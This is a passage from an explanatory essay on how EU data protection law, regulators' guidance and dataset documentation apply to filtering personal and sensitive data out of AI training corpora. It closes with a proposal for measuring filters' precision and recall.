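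The duty to delete sensitive data "as soon as it is identified" seems to favor developers who never look for it. The board partly addresses this problem by requiring measures in line with the state of the art and regular checks that they work, but it doesn't specify how well they must work. Its measures also target text that a filter wrongly keeps, and it sets no limit on how much harmless writing a developer may delete to be safe.

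Some of the other advice concerns the terms on which people published their text. Most developers would rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own purposes against the interests of the people in the data. If those people's interests outweigh the developer's, extra safeguards can change the result. The board's examples include leaving out pages that require a login and some publicly accessible pages, such as an online directory of names and addresses where the people listed may not realise that anyone can read it. This is close to Nissenbaum's view that public access doesn't make every use appropriate.

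The board also states that a missing robots.txt file is not consent. The developers of Apertus treated a missing file as permission to use a site, so they would need another justification for using those sites. Their approach could still be lawful, because legitimate interest doesn't depend on consent.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, and its exceptions fit web crawls badly. A developer can't ask millions of strangers for explicit consent, and often someone other than the person described made the facts public, as with Anna Keller's leaked clinic file. Since every filter misses something, a strict reading would make almost any large web crawl unlawful.

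The board looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines, which also process sensitive data without seeking it out. The court refused to exempt search engines from the prohibition, but held that the prohibition applies to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, an operator must check the links it shows in searches for a person's name only when that person asks, so it doesn't have to vet the whole web in advance.

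The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to training data if four conditions hold:

- The processing has relevant similarities to what a search engine does.
- The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, as a residue that remains despite efforts to avoid it.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and to what extent, the collection includes sensitive data, and therefore to prevent their collection.
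- The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

The measures in the last condition include the filtering, deletion and monitoring in the table above. The board wants a case-by-case analysis and warns that the judgment is not a general exemption. A company that scraped patient forums to build a medical chatbot would fail the second condition because it wanted the health data, while one that collected Keller's clinic file in a general crawl might meet it.

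The third condition is hard to reconcile with the others. A developer must show that its measures are effective, which is hard to do without estimating how much sensitive data there was and how much remains. But a developer with a good estimate can no longer say that the extent is impossible to assess. This difficulty of assessment is probably best read as applying before collection, since the board notes elsewhere that a developer often can't assess with reasonable certainty whether it will collect such data until it has done so. On this reading, a developer is excused for downloading sensitive data it couldn't foresee, but it must still search the text afterwards.

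Better classifiers would also make the condition harder to meet. If a later model can find nearly all sensitive facts at an affordable price, a developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have known what was in the text.

### Delisting a page and forgetting a fact

The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the comparison leaves out the feature that justified the court's leniency. A search engine can undo the harm to one person by removing a result on request, and the person can verify the removal, but nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. The developer can only filter the model's output, and the data stay in the weights. The board itself accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a model with current techniques.

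One reply is that delisting also restricts output. It removes a link from the results of a search for a person's name, but the page stays online and may still appear in other searches. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Keller's health when a user gives her name does something similar.

Filtering a model's output is less reliable than delisting a search result. A search engine can match a specific link exactly, but a model can express Keller's diagnosis in countless ways, and a user who describes her without naming her may get around the filter. If the model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't impose an output filter on people who run their own copies. The objection therefore seems right about most of what reaches the model, and it makes the filters that run before training more important than the guidelines' long list of measures suggests. Until training starts, the developer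 can delete Keller's file from the data as exactly as a search engine can delist it.

Retraining without the file would be another remedy, but it is expensive, and Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that removing some people's data can expose other people's.

The National Law Review article concludes that the guidelines in substance call for a "defensible record of diligence" rather than a demonstrable reduction in harm. That description is fair, because the standard contains no numbers. A developer could document its criteria, excluded sites and filters in great detail and still have a filter that misses half of the sensitive text.

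### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may replace this borrowed reasoning with an explicit rule. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would add an exception to Article 9 for special category data left over in AI training sets and models. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its own in February. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate, so the exception is not yet law.

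Under the exception in the Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data and remove any it still found in the training data or the model. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not apply to a developer that needed the sensitive data for its purpose. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes much the same arrangement in the October version.

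This would spare developers from arguing that a language model resembles a search engine. It would also make it matter when a developer searches for sensitive data. A developer who finds Keller's file before training must delete it, which takes almost no effort, while one who finds it afterwards may be allowed to keep the model and filter its answers. The duty to avoid collecting such data limits the advantage of searching late, but only if a regulator can tell whether the developer made a serious effort to avoid it.

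In their joint *Digital Omnibus* statement, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcome the aim of an exception for incidental and residual data but ask for a clearer scope.

A separate, more contentious provision in the October text would state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to process ordinary personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make such processing lawful almost automatically. Cornelißen thinks developers would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. If noyb is right, developers would have much less legal reason to filter out home addresses and other details that are private but not special category data.

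### What dataset documentation asks about

Developers have guidelines to follow, but someone outside the company also needs to know what they did. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reported a serious lack of transparency in the industry, especially about training data. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that in October 2026 the regulator announced data protection commitments from the largest developers and published its expectations. It also notes that the British and European approaches differ on documentation and on special category data.

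Researchers had proposed standard forms for documenting datasets well before regulators took an interest. The best known is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues introduced in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It is a list of questions for whoever creates a dataset. Several concern normative categories:

- Does the dataset contain confidential material, such as communications between doctors and patients or messages that were not public?
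- Can a reader identify individuals from it, directly or in combination with other data?
- Does it contain sensitive data, such as facts about health, religion, sexual orientation, finances or criminal history?
- Did the people concerned know about the collection, and did they consent?

These questions work well for a dataset of a few thousand interviews, but for a web crawl the true answers are that it contains some of everything and that almost nobody consented. Those answers could be the same for two corpora even if one had a hundred times as much medical data about private people as the other. A conscientious developer could add measurements, since the datasheet also has questions about cleaning and errors in the data, but no question requires a filter's error rate.

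*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposes a more structured alternative from Google. Its template has separate fields for sensitive data that the developer collected intentionally and unintentionally, and for how the developer handled them and what risks remain. The European exception would depend on the same distinction between intentional and unintentional collection. But a developer can report unintentionally collected data only if it finds them, so a weak detector makes a dataset look safer than it is.

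Both forms are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. It covers the types of data and their approximate size, the main public datasets, and the names and behaviour of the developer's crawlers. For scraped text, a large company must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, though a smaller company may list fewer.

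A large newspaper could use that list to find out whether a developer had scraped it, but Keller probably couldn't, because a personal blog or a small support forum is unlikely to be in the top tenth. The EDPB draft goes further, describing it as good practice for developers to publish a searchable list of the domains and page addresses they scraped, with the dates. Keller could look up her forum in such a list, but she still wouldn't know whether a filter had later removed her post.

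The Commission's template also has a section on processing, where the developer must describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and, in general terms, how it avoided or removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The developer doesn't have to report how many documents those methods removed, how many of the removals were mistakes, or how much illegal content they missed.

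### What developers disclose

The table compares one open project with three companies that keep their training data secret. The entries for Anthropic and Google come from the documents released with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

| Developer | Filters relevant to personal or restricted text | Share removed | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo 3) | Language models screen academic PDFs for personal information | 4.9% of the PDFs | Private text remaining in the published data |
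| OpenAI | Excludes some kinds of site, then masks personal details | Not disclosed | A released version of the masking tool |
| Anthropic | Crawler avoids pages that need a login; filtering includes "classification" | Not disclosed | Whether the crawler obeys a site's robots.txt |
| Google | "Safety filtering" and "quality filtering" | Not disclosed | Very little |

The Olmo team's account is by far the most useful. It describes no such screening for web pages, which shows that even an open project may leave much undone, but readers can notice this omission only because the team lists every step. If Anthropic or Google applied a privacy filter to one source and not to another, readers could not tell from these documents.

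The word "classification" could refer to a classifier for medical facts about private people or to one that removes spam. Google's description doesn't mention a separate step for personal data, but its safety filtering might include one.

OpenAI has disclosed more than the other two. Its model card for Privacy Filter reports precision, recall and several kinds of failure. However, those figures come from benchmarks, and OpenAI has not published results for the text it uses to train its main models. Releasing the filter was still valuable because it let Uppala test it independently, which a statement that the company uses advanced filtering would not have allowed. Uppala found much lower scores on other benchmarks.

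Developers can also disclose what they don't know. The team behind Apertus 1.5 gave figures showing that it had no evidence of the owners' wishes for most of one image-and-text collection. Saying only that it had honoured all known opt-outs would have been true but far less informative.

### Testing a closed model from outside

An outsider without access to the data can only question the model. If the model correctly states a private person's address without guessing or searching the web, some filter failed. A missing answer is much less informative. If the model doesn't reveal Keller's diagnosis, a filter might have caught it, later training might have taught the model to refuse, or the model might never have learned it, since models rarely repeat a detail that appeared once in their training data.

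A researcher could publish pages about invented people, wait for the next generation of models and then ask those models about the people. Wei and colleagues did something similar with biographies that they added to their own training data. On the open web, though, the researcher couldn't tell whether a developer had collected the pages. The researcher would also have to publish many copies of each page for a model to memorize it, and deduplication would probably remove most identical copies.

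Statistical tests for whether a model trained on a particular text don't easily solve this problem. The study of O'Reilly Media's paid books, for example, was inconclusive. Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify a bad filter, but they can't establish that a filter is good.

### What a checkable report would contain

To let others judge a normative filter, a developer would have to publish a small set of facts about it:

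- **The category**, in enough detail for a stranger to label texts the same way. This includes whether it covers dead people, public figures and people whom a reader could identify without a name.
- **The threshold** at which the filter acts.
- **Precision and recall** on a random sample of the corpus, with the number of texts that people read and how often they agreed.
- **The share removed**, for each source as well as overall.
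- **Results by language and by group**, for both kinds of error.

The random sample is the most important item and the most expensive. A benchmark can't replace it, because a classifier may do far worse on the web than on test data, as Minamoto and colleagues found. But their figures imply that only about 0.3% of Japanese web texts contain a legally sensitive fact about a named person, so a random sample of 10,000 texts would include only about 30. If the filter caught 27 of them, the measured recall would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

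To reduce that margin to three points, people would have to read about 126,000 texts. At one minute each, this would take 2,100 hours, or roughly one person's working year. That is very little work for a company that trains large models but a burden for a university, and repeating it in 20 languages would multiply the work. A developer could save effort by sampling more heavily from texts that mention people's names or score just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match the whole corpus.

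A filter can miss many sensitive texts even if reviewers find none in a small sample of what it kept. If they read n texts and all are clean, the true share of sensitive texts could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean texts, that limit is 0.1%, which would be 9.7 million missed documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents.

With an open corpus, outsiders can do part of this work themselves. Let f be the share of texts that the filter removed, P its precision, and m the share of the remaining texts that should also have gone. Then

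recall = fP / (fP + (1 − f)m).

An outsider can estimate m, the share of the remaining text that is private, by reading a sample of what was published. For the Olmo PDFs, f, the share removed, is 4.9%. If reviewers found that 1% of the remaining PDFs were private, to take an invented figure, recall would be at most 84%, even if every removal had been correct. At a precision of 70%, recall would be 78%.

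Outsiders can't measure P without reading the removed documents, and the developer can hardly publish those because the filter is meant to remove bank statements and medical records. For the same reason, nobody outside the project can find out whose harmless writing the filter deleted. An independent auditor would have to read a sample in confidence and publish only the rates.

Companies also have a legal motive not to publish their filters' recall. If 0.3% of 9.7 billion documents contained sensitive facts, a filter with 90% recall would leave about three million of those documents in the corpus. The true rate may be quite different for other languages and corpora, but a company that honestly reported any recall below 100% would be admitting that it had trained on data it was supposed to remove, while a competitor that never measured recall would avoid that admission.

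Regulators could change this incentive by accepting a measured error rate as evidence of diligence and ruling that developers who don't measure one have failed to show that their filter works. The EDPB draft already requires developers to be able to demonstrate that their measures are effective, so the final version would only need to specify what evidence is sufficient. Under the GDPR, national regulators can also demand access to personal data that a company holds, including the samples of kept and removed text used to calculate error rates.
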